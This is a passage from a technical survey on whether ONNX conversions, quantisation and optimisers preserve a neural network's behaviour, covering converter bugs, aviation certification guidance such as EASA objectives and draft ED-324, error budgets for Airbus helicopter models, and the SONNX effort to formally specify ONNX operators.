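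Conversions to 8-bit integers were less faithful, even when accuracy barely changed. ONNX Runtime's 8-bit version of the classifier ResNet-50 gave a different answer from the original on 4.07% of inputs. Its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because it corrected 102 of the original's mistakes while introducing 114 new ones. Two 8-bit versions made with different calibration images, which set the integer scales, disagreed with each other on 3.44% of inputs. A proof about the 32-bit file therefore establishes little about an 8-bit version, and a proof about one 8-bit version does not apply to another.

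### How large a difference counts

Jajal and colleagues counted outputs as different if any element differed by 10⁻⁷ or more, a threshold they took from PyTorch's exporter. *NNSmith* used 10⁻³. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 1 and 2 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so any difference in that range exceeds the 10⁻⁷ threshold. Some of the 320 mismatches may therefore be harmless rounding.

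Surprisingly few real models showed mismatches at this threshold. Rane found that conversions that preserved every answer could still change the raw scores by up to 0.0045, enough to fail even the looser test. Jajal and colleagues' test may have been more tolerant than their description suggests. PyTorch's checker at the time also allowed a relative difference of 10⁻³ by default, which would explain the result if they kept that setting.

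For verification, the acceptable difference between the original and converted networks' outputs depends on how close the original's output comes to the property's limit. In the worked network, a difference of 0.001 is harmless for "y is at most 1.5" but could break "y is at most 1.0005". Checking only that the top answer stays the same is not enough for either property, because both concern the value of the output.

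### Why some models fail

Jajal and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that changes to ONNX's operators cause faults. For each opset, they counted the operators added or updated and the issues users opened before the next release. The correlation was weak (ρ = 0.34, where 1 would mean that larger releases always had more issues). They concluded that exporters handle new opsets well. But after they merged some early releases and dropped the first and last, only about 11 data points remained, too few to distinguish a weak link from none. Exporters also adopt new opsets late, so the method may have matched some issues to the wrong release.

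The second explanation was that particular operators cause the faults. The random models with wrong outputs used almost the same operators as those with correct outputs, so single operators could not explain the difference. Sequences of operators looked more promising. Of the 320 models with wrong outputs, 312 contained a sequence that also occurred in another model with wrong outputs but never in a model with correct outputs.

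The evidence for TensorFlow is weak, because only 43 random models were converted correctly, and such a small group would lack many harmless sequences. The PyTorch result is stronger, with 96 of 100 faulty models compared against 881 correct ones. But nearly all the suspicious PyTorch sequences occurred in three models or fewer, and the researchers did not test the sequences in isolation. A link between sequences and faults is plausible, since optimisers look for patterns of neighbouring nodes. The exporters' own test suites shared only 37 sequences with the faulty models, so they would probably miss many such faults.

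### Converting between frameworks

Moving a model from one framework to another often takes two converters, one into ONNX and one out of it. Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023), in *DeltaNN*, tried 36 such conversions, moving three image classifiers between four frameworks. Eleven crashed. Another 15 produced a model that labelled some images differently, and 11 of those changed the labels of more than 35% of images. The other 10 conversions worked, though Jajal and colleagues cite the study as finding 10 failures. Changing the compiler's optimisation level changed no labels.

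In *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023), Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues traced one of these faults. After conversion from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, a version for small devices, the classifier InceptionV3 gave different labels for 240 of 5,500 images. The label on one image changed from wallaby to Italian greyhound. The converter had altered the weights by up to about 0.01. When the researchers copied the original weights back, the differences disappeared on the images they retested.

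Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of repair in a tool called *FetaFix*. It compares the input settings, weights, layer settings and graphs of the original and converted models, and ranks the layers by how unusual their outputs are on images whose labels changed. It then copies settings one at a time from the original model to the converted one, keeping a change if more labels agree. The tool found 755 suspicious differences in the 15 faulty conversions and repaired 462 of them, mostly weights. Twelve conversions then matched the original on every label, and two more improved, one from 48.9% disagreement to 0.33%.

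FetaFix ignores any difference whose repair does not improve the labels. That makes sense for ordinary use of a classifier, but a verifier needs the converted model to compute the same function as the original on every input. FetaFix repaired only 12 of 254 differences in layer settings, most of which involved padding. Some of the rest may be different ways of writing the same calculation, and others may matter only for images outside the test set.

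### Faults in the ONNX Optimizer

Another tool can introduce errors into a correctly exported model when it simplifies the file. The ONNX project's ONNX Optimizer offers 47 rewrites, many of them similar to DNNV's. In *DiTOX*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) tested the optimizer on 130 published models with a tool first called OODTE. The tool runs each model before and after optimisation. If the outputs differ or the optimizer crashes, it applies the rewrites one at a time to find the cause.

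With the default settings, the optimizer crashed or produced an invalid file for 12 models (9.2%). Outputs changed for 28 of 93 classifiers and 5 of 30 models that locate objects in images. The researchers traced the problems to 15 bugs, 14 of them new, which affected nine of the rewrites and the optimizer's general code.

No classifier's top answer changed. Only the order of the five or ten highest-scoring labels did, and for most models this affected less than 1% of images. The worst case was a version of ResNet-50, where the top ten changed for 13% of images. Louloudakis and Rajan treat every change as a fault because the optimizer does not alter numerical precision. But merging nodes changes where a program rounds, as folding batch normalisation showed, and rounding can reorder labels with almost equal scores. The 30% of classifiers with changed outputs is therefore not a count of serious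 errors.

One of the faulty rewrites was meant to fold batch normalisation into a convolution. For some models, it left several extra nodes for the individual operations in the normalisation formula instead of producing a single convolution. A verifier that supports only the simpler form could then reject the file.

The optimizer also silently upgraded old files from IR version 3 to version 4. Version 3 requires every initializer to be listed as a graph input, which lets a caller replace the weights, but version 4 drops this requirement. The upgrade may explain some of the changed outputs, because a runtime can merge more nodes when the weights are constant.

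### What a verification team can check

The most direct check is to compare the converted model's outputs with the original's. PyTorch's exporter can do this with ONNX Runtime, but the option is off by default, while optimisation is on. The choice of inputs matters because a faulty export can agree with the original on some of them. The export in the first section, with transB set to 1 by mistake, agrees with the trained network whenever x2 = 0, so tests using only such inputs would never expose it. Rane suggests using the inputs on which the original model is least certain. A set of 200 such inputs exposed every conversion that changed at least 0.5% of answers in the full test.

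A comparison checks only the inputs tested, and its result also depends on the runtime. *NNSmith* found 12 bugs in ONNX Runtime, and *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) presents a tool that searches for unknown bugs in ONNX Runtime's graph optimisations. Running the file with optimisation turned off, or in a second runtime, reduces the chance that a runtime bug hides a fault in the file.

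Checking shapes and data types at every node takes little computation and would catch the keepdims mistake, but it misses errors that rearrange numbers without changing the shape. *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026) describes such an error in how ONNX-MLIR, a compiler for ONNX models, handles SpaceToDepth, an operator that turns blocks of pixels into channels. For two channels containing a, b, c, d and e, f, g, h, ONNX requires the order a, e, b, f, c, g, d, h, but the compiler returned a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h. The transB mistake also passes a shape check, because the weight matrix is square.

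A team should also record the versions of the framework, exporter, optimiser and runtime, the opset and IR version, and a checksum of every file the verifier reads. For an 8-bit model, it should also record the calibration data. This record lets others repeat the conversion and helps them detect silent changes like the optimiser's upgrade, but a faulty conversion can also be repeatable.

The strongest check is to prove that two files are equivalent. A team can merge the two graphs so that they share inputs, subtract one output from the other, and use a verifier to prove that the difference stays between −δ and δ for every permitted input. This gives a bound that testing cannot provide, at least over the real numbers. The proof can be hard even for simple networks. The three-node and five-node versions of the worked network always give the same output, but interval arithmetic puts each output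 between 0 and 2, so it can only show that the outputs differ by at most 2. Specialised tools such as ReluDiff get tighter bounds by tracking the difference from layer to layer. *ProCerDCL* (2026) aims instead for a probabilistic guarantee about compiler optimisations.

An equivalence proof can check an optimiser's changes or compare the files from two exporters, but it cannot compare a file with the original PyTorch program, because the verifier can read the program only after export. The proof also depends on the verifier's importer. If the importer ignores the transB attribute, the verifier will report that two files differing only in that attribute are equivalent, even when they compute different functions.

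## Aviation asks for an unambiguous model description, 2023 to 2026

The avionics software standard DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) assumes the conventional practice of starting from requirements and tracing each piece of code back to one of them. Neural networks do not fit this practice because their weights come from training, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement. Training frameworks are also poorly suited to the small computers on an aircraft, so engineers have to produce a second program to run the trained network on board. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list the subtle differences between the training and onboard environments among the obstacles to approval in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

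Whoever produces the second program needs a specification of what to compute, which a requirement such as "the average error must stay below 3%" doesn't provide. European guidance therefore places a written description of the trained model between training and implementation. In practice this description can be an ONNX file, the same file that a verifier reads. A proof about the file also applies to the specification for the onboard program, provided everyone interprets the file the same way.

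### What EASA expects

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is non-binding guidance, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA already bases its conditions for individual projects on it. Several of the paper's objectives concern the step from the trained model to the onboard program.

| Objective | What a company seeking approval should do |
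|---|---|
| LM-15 | Capture the description of the trained model |
| IMP-01 | Write down the implementation requirements, including how far the two models' outputs may differ |
| IMP-02 | Validate the description and these requirements |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimisation, and check its effect on the model |
| IMP-06 | Verify that none of these steps has adversely altered the model's properties |
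| IMP-07 | Assess the differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the onboard program |
| IMP-08 | Measure the onboard program's performance on the test data |

LM-15 is a single sentence and does not specify a format for the description or how precise it should be. EASA is more demanding about the later steps. For IMP-06, it expects companies to need special techniques such as formal methods, which include neural network verifiers.

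EASA lists Winograd convolution among the optimisations a company may make at this stage, as long as the model's behaviour stays within the stated tolerances. Those tolerances matter because Jia and Rinard refuted real-valued proofs for this algorithm in half of their cases.

### ED-324 is still a draft

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main project is a standard for developing airborne and air traffic systems that use machine learning, called ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a 2025 paper by Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, restates the draft standard's demands as two objectives. The model description must unambiguously define each operator's function and the rules for combining operators, and the deployed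 model must preserve that meaning.

The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change in service. It will also go no higher than design assurance level C, on a scale where A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, so it will offer no route to approval for the most critical functions.

The draft is late. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but as of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of December 31. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

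EASA's regulations are not final either. The agency proposed general rules on AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses in September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the rules to individual areas of aviation. Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, is also a proposal, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until August 12.

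Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration finds the draft of ED-324 too focused on the development process and wants more evidence about the deployed program. Such evidence would make approval depend less on the model description. But if researchers can prove a property only for the description, a company would still have to show that the deployed program matches that description.

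### Four levels of precision

Valot and colleagues define four levels at which a description can specify a model's meaning, each including everything in the level before. The last column shows each level for the sum x1 + x2 − 1 in the worked network.

| Level | What the description adds | In the worked network |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | A mathematical formula for each operator | x1 + x2 − 1 over the real numbers |
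| SL1 | The type of number, and what happens when a result is outside its range | The same formula with 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| SL2 | The order of all scalar operations, and the approximations used for functions such as exp | First t = x1 + x2, then t − 1 |
| SL3 | The registers, arithmetic units and rounding rule that carry out each operation | Round t to 32 bits before subtracting 1 |

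In the earlier rounding example, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.00000005, the result depended on the order of additions, which SL1 does not specify. SL2 fixes the order but still allows two results. A processor that rounds t to 32 bits gets 0, while one that keeps t in a more precise register gets 0.00000005. Only SL3 determines the result, and at that level the compiler matters too, because it decides which values stay in registers and whether to use fused multiply-add.

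Valot and colleagues judge that ONNX reaches SL0 only "more or less", because some operator definitions lack critical details. It falls short of SL1. An ONNX file gives the type of each tensor, but the format does not generally define what happens when a result is too large for that type. An SL1 description has to specify, for example, the result of 127 + 1 for 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127. The definitions of some operators, such as QuantizeLinear, do cover such cases.

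A verifier that reasons over real numbers needs only SL0, so its main problem is missing operator details. A floating-point proof needs either a description at a level above SL0 or, as in Murray's method, error bounds that hold for any order of additions.

Work on more precise descriptions began before Valot and colleagues' paper. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), by Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, extended another exchange format, NNEF, with a model of how the operations execute. This lets engineers divide a network among parallel processors without changing its meaning. The paper also announced a working group to propose a version of ONNX for aeronautics. A group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is now defining ONNX's operators more precisely.

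### An error budget for the deployed model

A company could avoid the question of meaning by repeating every check on the deployed program. It could also reverse-engineer the training framework and reproduce its arithmetic exactly, but the framework changes regularly, so the work would apply to only one version. As a compromise, Valot and colleagues propose letting the deployed model differ from the training model by an amount small enough to preserve the results of the earlier checks.

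The simplest case is a requirement on the largest error. Let t(x) be the correct answer for input x, f(x) the training model's output and d(x) the deployed model's output. Suppose the training model's largest error on the test set is E, and the requirement allows at most R. For every test input,

|d(x) − t(x)| ≤ |d(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − t(x)| ≤ |d(x) − f(x)| + E.

If the two models never differ by more than R − E, the right-hand side is at most R and the deployed model meets the requirement. No larger allowance is safe in general, because the deviation could be in the same direction as the error on the worst input. If E equals R, the deployed model has to match the training model exactly.

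For example, one of the helicopter models in the study has a largest error of 0.55 and a limit of 1.0, which leaves a margin of 0.45 (the paper prints 0.44). A limit of 1.0 would exclude nothing if the output runs from 0 to 1, as it does in a later version of the model in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026).

Other measures of error have their own formulas, and the smallest resulting allowance becomes the limit for the deployed model. The data scientists check the training model against the correct answers. The software team then only has to compare the two models' outputs, which it can do without the correct answers or the original requirements.

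### From the ONNX file to C code

Valot and colleagues tried the method on two models trained in the Keras framework. One estimates a helicopter's weight, which no onboard sensor measures. It uses three layers of LSTM, a type of recurrent network that carries information from one time step to the next, followed by a dense (fully connected) layer. The other estimates loads on the aircraft using three dense layers and ReLU activations.

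The researchers exported both models to ONNX, but they always had to alter the files before the C code generators could use them, because some operators or settings were unsupported. Two generators, onnx2c and ACETONE, then worked for the dense network. ACETONE was designed for safety-critical systems. These tools raise the description from SL1 to SL2, because the C code fixes the order of the operations.

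None of the generators considered supported ONNX's LSTM operator, so the researchers rebuilt the weight estimator by hand in SCADE, a commercial modelling tool for safety-critical software, and generated the C code from that model. The ONNX file served as a specification for people to read. This makes gaps in the operator definitions more serious, because a person has to decide what an unclear definition means, whereas a program can stop with an error at an unsupported operator.

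Each of these steps needs its own justification. Valot and colleagues say it is unclear whether a converted model is equivalent to the original unless the company has qualified the converter, has enough in-service experience with it, or reviews both versions of the model.

### Results for the two helicopter models

The C programs ran on an NXP T1042, an embedded processor, with compiler optimisations turned off. The researchers also ran both ONNX models on an Intel server, using a modified runtime that could emulate other number formats. BF16 is a 16-bit floating-point format that keeps fewer digits than the usual FP16 but covers a wider range, and INT12 is a 12-bit integer format.

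The table gives the largest deviation from the training model over 4,288 test inputs for the LSTM and 2,000 for the dense network.

| Version | LSTM (limit 0.008) | Dense network (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point, server | 0.0000006, pass | – |
| 32-bit floating point, server | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
| 32-bit floating point, C code on the T1042 | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass (both generators) |
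| FP16 | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| BF16 | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| INT16 | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| INT14 | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| INT12 | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| INT10 | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

The 32-bit versions' deviations are more than 10,000 times smaller than their limits. For these two models, the choice of code generator, compiler and processor hardly mattered. The close match on the LSTM suggests that the researchers made no serious mistake when they rebuilt it by hand. The 64-bit version's arithmetic is more accurate, but it deviates about as much as the 32-bit versions because the training model rounds to 32 bits.

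Two results for the dense network look wrong, probably because Valot and colleagues truncated numbers instead of rounding them. They give deviations of 10⁻² for BF16 and INT14 but mark both as failing a limit of 0.015. A deviation of 0.018, for example, would be truncated to 10⁻². They also print one allowance as 0.029, where 0.03 − 0.0003 is 0.0297.

A version that exceeds its limit may still meet all the requirements, because the budget assumes that every deviation makes an error worse. The company would have to check that version directly against the correct answers.

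### The limits should be stricter

The limits of 0.008 and 0.015 come from R², which measures how much of the variation in the correct answers the model explains. It equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the correct answers. If e is the training model's error on an input and v is the deployed model's deviation from it, then

new mean squared error = mean of (e + v)² = mean of e² + mean of v² + 2 · mean of e·v.

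Valot and colleagues assume that if no deviation is larger than ε, the mean of e·v is at most ε times the size of the average error. Positive and negative errors cancel in that average, but nothing cancels in the mean of e·v when the deviations have the same signs as the errors. The bound should therefore use the mean absolute error.

Two inputs are enough to show the difference. If the errors are 1 and −1, the average error is 0 and the mean squared error is 1. With ε = 0.1, the published formula limits the mean squared error to 1.01. But deviations of 0.1 and −0.1 change the errors to 1.1 and −1.1, which raises the mean squared error to 1.21.

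With the corrected bound, the printed figures give a limit of about 0.003 for both models. The 32-bit versions still pass easily. The verdicts on the dense network stay the same, and BF16 and INT14 now clearly fail. The FP16 version of the LSTM, with a deviation of 0.003, is too close to the limit to judge from the printed digits.

### Test inputs and all inputs

The corrected budget shows that the deployed model meets its requirements on the test set, but it does not limit the deviation on other inputs. Valot and colleagues acknowledge this. They used the test inputs for simplicity and leave a sound proof of the limit to future research. They also doubt that the test set, which EASA prescribes for IMP-08, is sufficient or even appropriate for checking an implementation.

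Their method compares outputs without needing to know the correct answers, so a team can run it on as many extra inputs as it likes. The researchers suggest giving a bound on the probability that the deviation exceeds the limit. If the 4,288 LSTM inputs were a random sample of real flights, finding no violations would put that probability below about 0.07%, with 95% confidence. Such a bound could be useful for a requirement about average performance, but a rare input could still produce a large deviation.

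A verifier's result applies to the deployed model only if there is a limit, like δ in the first section, that holds for every permitted input. Murray's error bounds could in principle provide such a limit for the dense helicopter model, but not for the LSTM.

### Requiring identical outputs

Bit-exact replication requires the deployed model to give exactly the same output as the training model. Developers then have no tolerance to justify, but every choice down to SL3 can affect the result. Valot and colleagues cite a 2024 study of ACAS Xu that considered this approach and found it costly because running the training model involves so many components. All the 32-bit versions in their own experiments deviated slightly, so none would have met this requirement.

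The 2026 version of the weight estimator nevertheless requires bit-exact replication. Valot and colleagues assume design assurance level C for it and again describe the model in ONNX. The new model reads 14 flight parameters at 25 time steps. It has a simpler structure, with one bidirectional LSTM layer, one dense layer and a final step that keeps the output within its range.

They also changed the LSTM. A standard LSTM uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to control how much information passes through. The new one uses a clamp, which returns 0 if x is below 0, 1 if x is above 1, and x otherwise. Clamps also replace the ReLUs, whose outputs have no upper limit. The researchers wanted faster code and bounded values, but replacing the sigmoid also removes the exponential function, whose last digits depend on the maths library. The sigmoid has to be replaced before training because the clamp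 differs too much from it to be swapped in afterwards. At x = 0, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the clamp gives 0.

The onboard software keeps the algorithm and the weights separate. SCADE generates C code for the algorithm, and the weights are in a data file with its own configuration control. Airbus can then retrain the model without changing the code or the documents that support its approval. A verifier's proof depends on the weights as well as the algorithm, so each retraining would require a new proof.

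## Writing down what ONNX operators mean, 2024 to 2026

The engineers who rebuilt Airbus's first weight estimator by hand had to know exactly what each operator in the ONNX file does. Valot and colleagues complained that some operator definitions lack critical details. The current documentation does have such gaps, although they vary a lot between operators.

### What ONNX defines well

ONNX's rules for graphs are fairly precise. It defines a tensor as a pair (V, S), where S is the shape and V is a list of values whose length is the product of the dimensions in S. In the worked network, W1 is the pair ([1, 1, −1, 1], [2, 2]). A graph has no side effects, and a model without random operators "is expected to produce the same output" whenever it gets the same input. The specification does not state whether this also holds between runtimes that round differently.

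Some operators, which ONNX calls functions, have something close to a formal definition. ONNX defines each one as a small graph of simpler operators, though a runtime may use its own faster code instead. ONNX defines the simpler operators, including Add, Conv and the two pooling operators discussed below, with prose, examples and a Python program.

The specification refers to IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, for how floating-point numbers are represented but not for how an operator rounds its result.

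### Convolution is still one sentence

A convolution slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the input values beneath them and adds the products. In January 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues objected that ONNX describes this operator in one sentence, and it still does. According to all three versions of ONNX's *Conv*, from opsets 1, 11 and 22, the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". The rest of the page covers attributes and input shapes and gives no formula.

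Someone who knew only this page could not tell whether to reverse the kernel, because every kernel in its examples consists entirely of ones. With an input row of 1, 2, 4 and a kernel of 1, 0, −1, multiplying in order gives 1 − 4 = −3. Mathematicians reverse the kernel first, which gives 4 − 1 = 3, but deep learning frameworks don't.

The text specifies how many cells of padding to add around the input but not what they contain. The examples settle this. In the first one, the top left corner of the output is 12, the sum of the four input numbers under the kernel (0, 1, 5 and 6), so the padding must count as 0.

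The size of the output is less clear. ONNX describes the dimensions as "functions of the kernel size, stride size, and pad lengths" but doesn't give the functions. For a row of six numbers, a kernel of three and a step of two, the usual calculation gives (6 − 3)/2 + 1 = 2.5 outputs, which frameworks round down to 2. The division is exact in every example with explicit padding, so none of them shows the rounding. Version 1 explained that the padding mode VALID means no padding, but versions 11 and 22 list VALID without explaining it.

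Most people who write importers know the answers from PyTorch, so these gaps probably cause few mistakes in ordinary networks. They matter more to someone who wants to prove an importer correct, or to defend a hand-written program to a certification authority, because the page has no definition to check the code against.

ONNX's current rules for new operators are much stricter. They require a formula or pseudocode, a Python implementation, tests of unusual cases, and approval from two members of the group responsible for operators. Updates to existing operators are supposed to follow largely the same process. Even so, the sentence on convolution remained after the update in opset 22, which added a number type.

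### Addition and numbers that are out of range

Add also has to handle tensors of different shapes, and ONNX gives a complete rule for combining the shapes. The rule aligns them from the right and fills in missing dimensions with 1. Each pair of dimensions must then be equal or include a 1, which stretches to match the other. For example, shapes (1, 4, 5) and (2, 3, 1, 1) give (2, 3, 4, 5). According to ONNX, this is the same as broadcasting in NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, but a reader can apply the rule without consulting NumPy.

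As with Gemm, automatic broadcasting began with opset 7. Before that, a node could have an axis attribute that set where the smaller tensor lined up with the larger one. Suppose a file adds [10, 20] to [[1, 2], [3, 4]]. The result is [[11, 12], [23, 24]] in opset 6 with axis set to 0, but [[11, 22], [13, 24]] in opset 7. An importer that applied the opset 7 rule to the older file would produce a tensor of the right shape with incorrect values.

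ONNX's *Add* has accepted 8-bit and 16-bit integers since opset 14 but does not specify what happens when a sum is too large for the type. For 8-bit signed integers, NumPy wraps 127 + 1 around to −128, while other software may stop at the largest value, 127. The difference can decide whether a property holds. If both inputs lie between 0 and 127, the sum is never negative in software that stops at 127, but it can be negative in software that wraps. ONNX's tests for *Add* use random integers below 24, so no sum exceeds 46 and both kinds of software pass.

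A few operators do address overflow. *ConvInteger* requires that the products never overflow and allows their sum to overflow "if and only if in 32 bits", but doesn't define the result when it does.

### Pooling at the edge of the input

AveragePool works like MaxPool but returns each window's average. Both have a ceil_mode setting, which rounds the number of windows up instead of down. The description of the output ends with "Floor value of the dimension is used", which contradicts this setting.

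Rounding up the output size can create a window that contains no input cells. One of ONNX's MaxPool examples has a 2 × 2 input, a window of one cell and a step of two. The formula gives 1.5 in each direction, which rounds up to 2, so there should be four outputs. Three of the four windows would lie entirely outside the input, but the example's expected output is a single number. The text of version 12 contains only the formula. Version 22 adds that windows starting in the padding on the right do not count. That explains the example only if "padding" includes cells outside the input even when, as here, the node has no padding.

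The same ambiguity affects the output of ONNX's *AveragePool*. Suppose a node averages the row 1, 2, 3, 4 with a window of three, a step of two and ceil_mode on. The second window covers 3, 4 and one cell beyond the end. The count_include_pad setting determines whether padding counts towards the average. If it is on but the node has no padding, it is unclear whether the extra cell counts, so the second average could be 7/3 or 3.5. One of the page's tests fills such cells with 0 when the setting is on, which suggests that they count. For the size formula, the page links to PyTorch's documentation of max pooling, which has no count_include_pad setting.

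The tests can also depart from the text without anyone noticing. MaxPool is supposed to ignore padding, and most of its tests mark the padded cells as "not a number" so the calculation can skip them. One large test fills them with 0 instead. A padded 0 could be the maximum only if every other value in the window were negative, which practically never happens because even the corner window contains 64 random numbers.

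### The checker and the reference implementation

ONNX provides a checker that examines a file and a Python program, the reference implementation, that runs it. Neither closes the gaps above.

ONNX (2026) describes the checker as a best-effort tool and warns that a model can pass even if some of its nodes violate the specification. Loading a file does not run the checker, so an importer has to call it separately. A passing result also does not show that the file matches the trained network, since the file with the wrong transB value from the first section is valid ONNX.

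ONNX's reference implementation and the expected outputs in its tests rely heavily on NumPy. *Sionnx* (2019), which presented an early test generator, called it tedious and error-prone to write complicated operators using NumPy alone. It proposed a language for describing operators, from which a program could generate tests and check the results against established frameworks. This catches mistakes in one program by comparing it with others, but if they disagree, somebody still has to decide which is right.

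The ONNX project does not yet consider the reference implementation safe to run on files from untrusted sources, and the project's automated tests with malformed inputs do not cover it. These warnings concern attacks and crashes more than wrong answers. The project also offers no proof that the implementation's Python code matches the written description, and for an operator like Conv, the description specifies too little for such a proof to show much. In a draft from February 2026, the project excluded runtimes such as ONNX Runtime from its assurances because they are separate projects.

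### The Safe ONNX working group

SONNX, founded in 2024, is writing the missing definitions. It grew out of the aviation research described in the previous section. ANITI's *Objectives of the chair* describes a research programme in Toulouse led by Claire Pagetti of ONERA and Mélanie Ducoffe and Adrien Gauffriau of Airbus. Pagetti and Gauffriau had worked on the formal description of NNEF models, and members of the programme now contribute to SONNX. Several of them also help write ED-324, so the same small community is writing both the requirement for an unambiguous description and one way to meet it.

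IRT Saint Exupéry, a French aerospace research institute, leads the group with Airbus. *Dependable AI*, from the Portuguese company Critical Software, lists the other members as Thales, ONERA, the French research agency CEA, the University of Minho and Critical Software.

The group wants to produce a profile, a restricted and more precisely defined part of ONNX. In *SONNX*, a talk at the DATE 2026 conference, Jenn said the aim is to meet industrial and safety requirements without diverging from the standard. If the profile only excludes features and fills gaps, every file that follows it is still a valid ONNX file, so existing exporters can write it and existing runtimes can load it.

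The group's planned results include written and formal specifications of operators and graphs, a reference implementation with proofs, and tests. As of May 2026, it had not announced a release date. That month, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) still described ONNX as lacking a formal semantics.

SONNX is a working group and cannot change ONNX by itself. ONNX's *working groups* explains that these groups are temporary and submit their results to ONNX's permanent groups for approval. If the permanent groups reject a definition, it could remain a separate aviation document, and developers of verifiers and runtimes would have less reason to follow it.

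### Add, from a description to C code

In 2026 members of SONNX presented *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* at SAIV, a symposium on AI verification. For each operator, the method in the paper's repository starts with a document that explains the operator to human readers in words, mathematics and examples. The document also lists restrictions on the inputs and attributes, and indicates whether each restriction comes from ONNX or from the SONNX profile.

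The researchers then translate the document into Why3, a system for proving that programs do what a specification requires. They write an abstract version, which states what the result must be, and a concrete version, which computes it. Take a simplified Add that accepts only two tensors of the same shape. The abstract version would be:

C has the same shape as A and B, and C[i] = A[i] + B[i] for every index i.

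This sentence doesn't mention memory or loops. The concrete version works on a block of memory, as a C program does:

```
for k = 0 to size - 1:
    c[k] = a[k] + b[k]
```

The concrete version refines the abstract one if every result the program returns for a permitted input is one that the abstract version allows. Several concrete versions can refine the same abstract one, and the proof shows that this one does.

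The proof has to connect an index such as "row r, column s" with a position in memory. The repository uses row-major order, so in a tensor with two rows and three columns that element is at position 3r + s. The proof also needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each step. Here the invariant is that the first k positions of c contain the correct sums. When the loop ends, k equals the size of the tensor, so every position is correct.

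Trying to prove this exposes the gap in ONNX's description of integers. For whole numbers, 127 + 1 is 128, but a program using signed 8-bit integers cannot return 128, so the proof fails. To give the operator an exact meaning, someone has to either exclude such inputs or define the sum as wrapping around.

After the proof succeeds, Why3 generates C code from the concrete version. The repository compiles this code with an ordinary C compiler, but only to check that it is valid C.

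### Why convolution is harder

A written definition of Conv has to supply the formula that ONNX omits. For one input with a single spatial dimension and no channel groups, it is

Y[m, i] = B[m] + Σ_c Σ_k W[m, c, k] · X[c, s·i + d·k − p].

Here m is the output channel, i the position in the output, c the input channel and k the position in the kernel. The step is s, the spacing between kernel cells is d, and p is the padding at the start. X counts as 0 outside its range. The formula uses k in the same direction for W and X, so it does not reverse the kernel. If the input has length n, the kernel length K and the padding at the end is q, the number of output positions is

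⌊(n + p + q − d·(K − 1) − 1)/s⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the earlier row of six numbers this gives 2.

Restrictions can remove some of the remaining questions. For example, a profile that required explicit padding would not need to define VALID. ONNX already marks automatic padding as deprecated for pooling, but not for convolution.

The concrete program is much longer than the one for Add. For a batch of images, a direct version has seven nested loops: over the images, the output channels, the two output dimensions, the input channels and the two kernel dimensions. Each loop needs its own invariant. For an inner loop, this might be that the running total equals the bias plus all the products so far. The program also has to check each position before reading it. With one cell of padding, the first product for i = 0 uses X at position −1. The formula treats this value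 as 0, but a C program that read position −1 would access memory outside the array.

The repository's guide lists a written description of Conv but no proof for it. The other operators it names are Add, Sigmoid and MatMul. It also includes a specification of logistic regression, a very small model with only a weighted sum and a sigmoid. Critical Software reports that the researchers proved properties such as robustness for neural networks specified in this way.

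### How much work the proofs take

The repository's proofs are only partly automatic. Why3 turns each claim into logical statements and passes them to solvers such as Alt-Ergo, Z3 and CVC5. Some proofs succeed only after a person chooses specific transformations in Why3. A user who replays the proofs may have to give the solvers more time and install matching versions.

An internship offer gives a rough idea of the effort. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Élaboration d’un environnement de simulation d’applications LET distribuées* (2025) planned six months for a final-year student to describe a set of operators, specify them in Why3, prove the specifications, generate C and OCaml code, and test it. The student did not need to know Why3 or ONNX, because they could use finished operators as examples. This suggests that work on simple operators is becoming routine but is still slow. *The CAISAR Platform*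 (2025) counted 193 operators in ONNX.

Floating-point arithmetic is a harder problem. The repository defines its own floating-point data type, but its guide does not specify whether the proofs account for rounding. If they treat the numbers as real, they show only that the program has the right formula, ignoring rounding in the C code. That would meet SL0, the lowest of Valot and colleagues' four levels, with the missing details filled in. If the proofs include rounding, the abstract version of Conv must either fix the order of the additions or allow a range of results. Sigmoid also raises the earlier problem that the last digits of an exponential depend on the maths library.

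### Graphs that can run in any order

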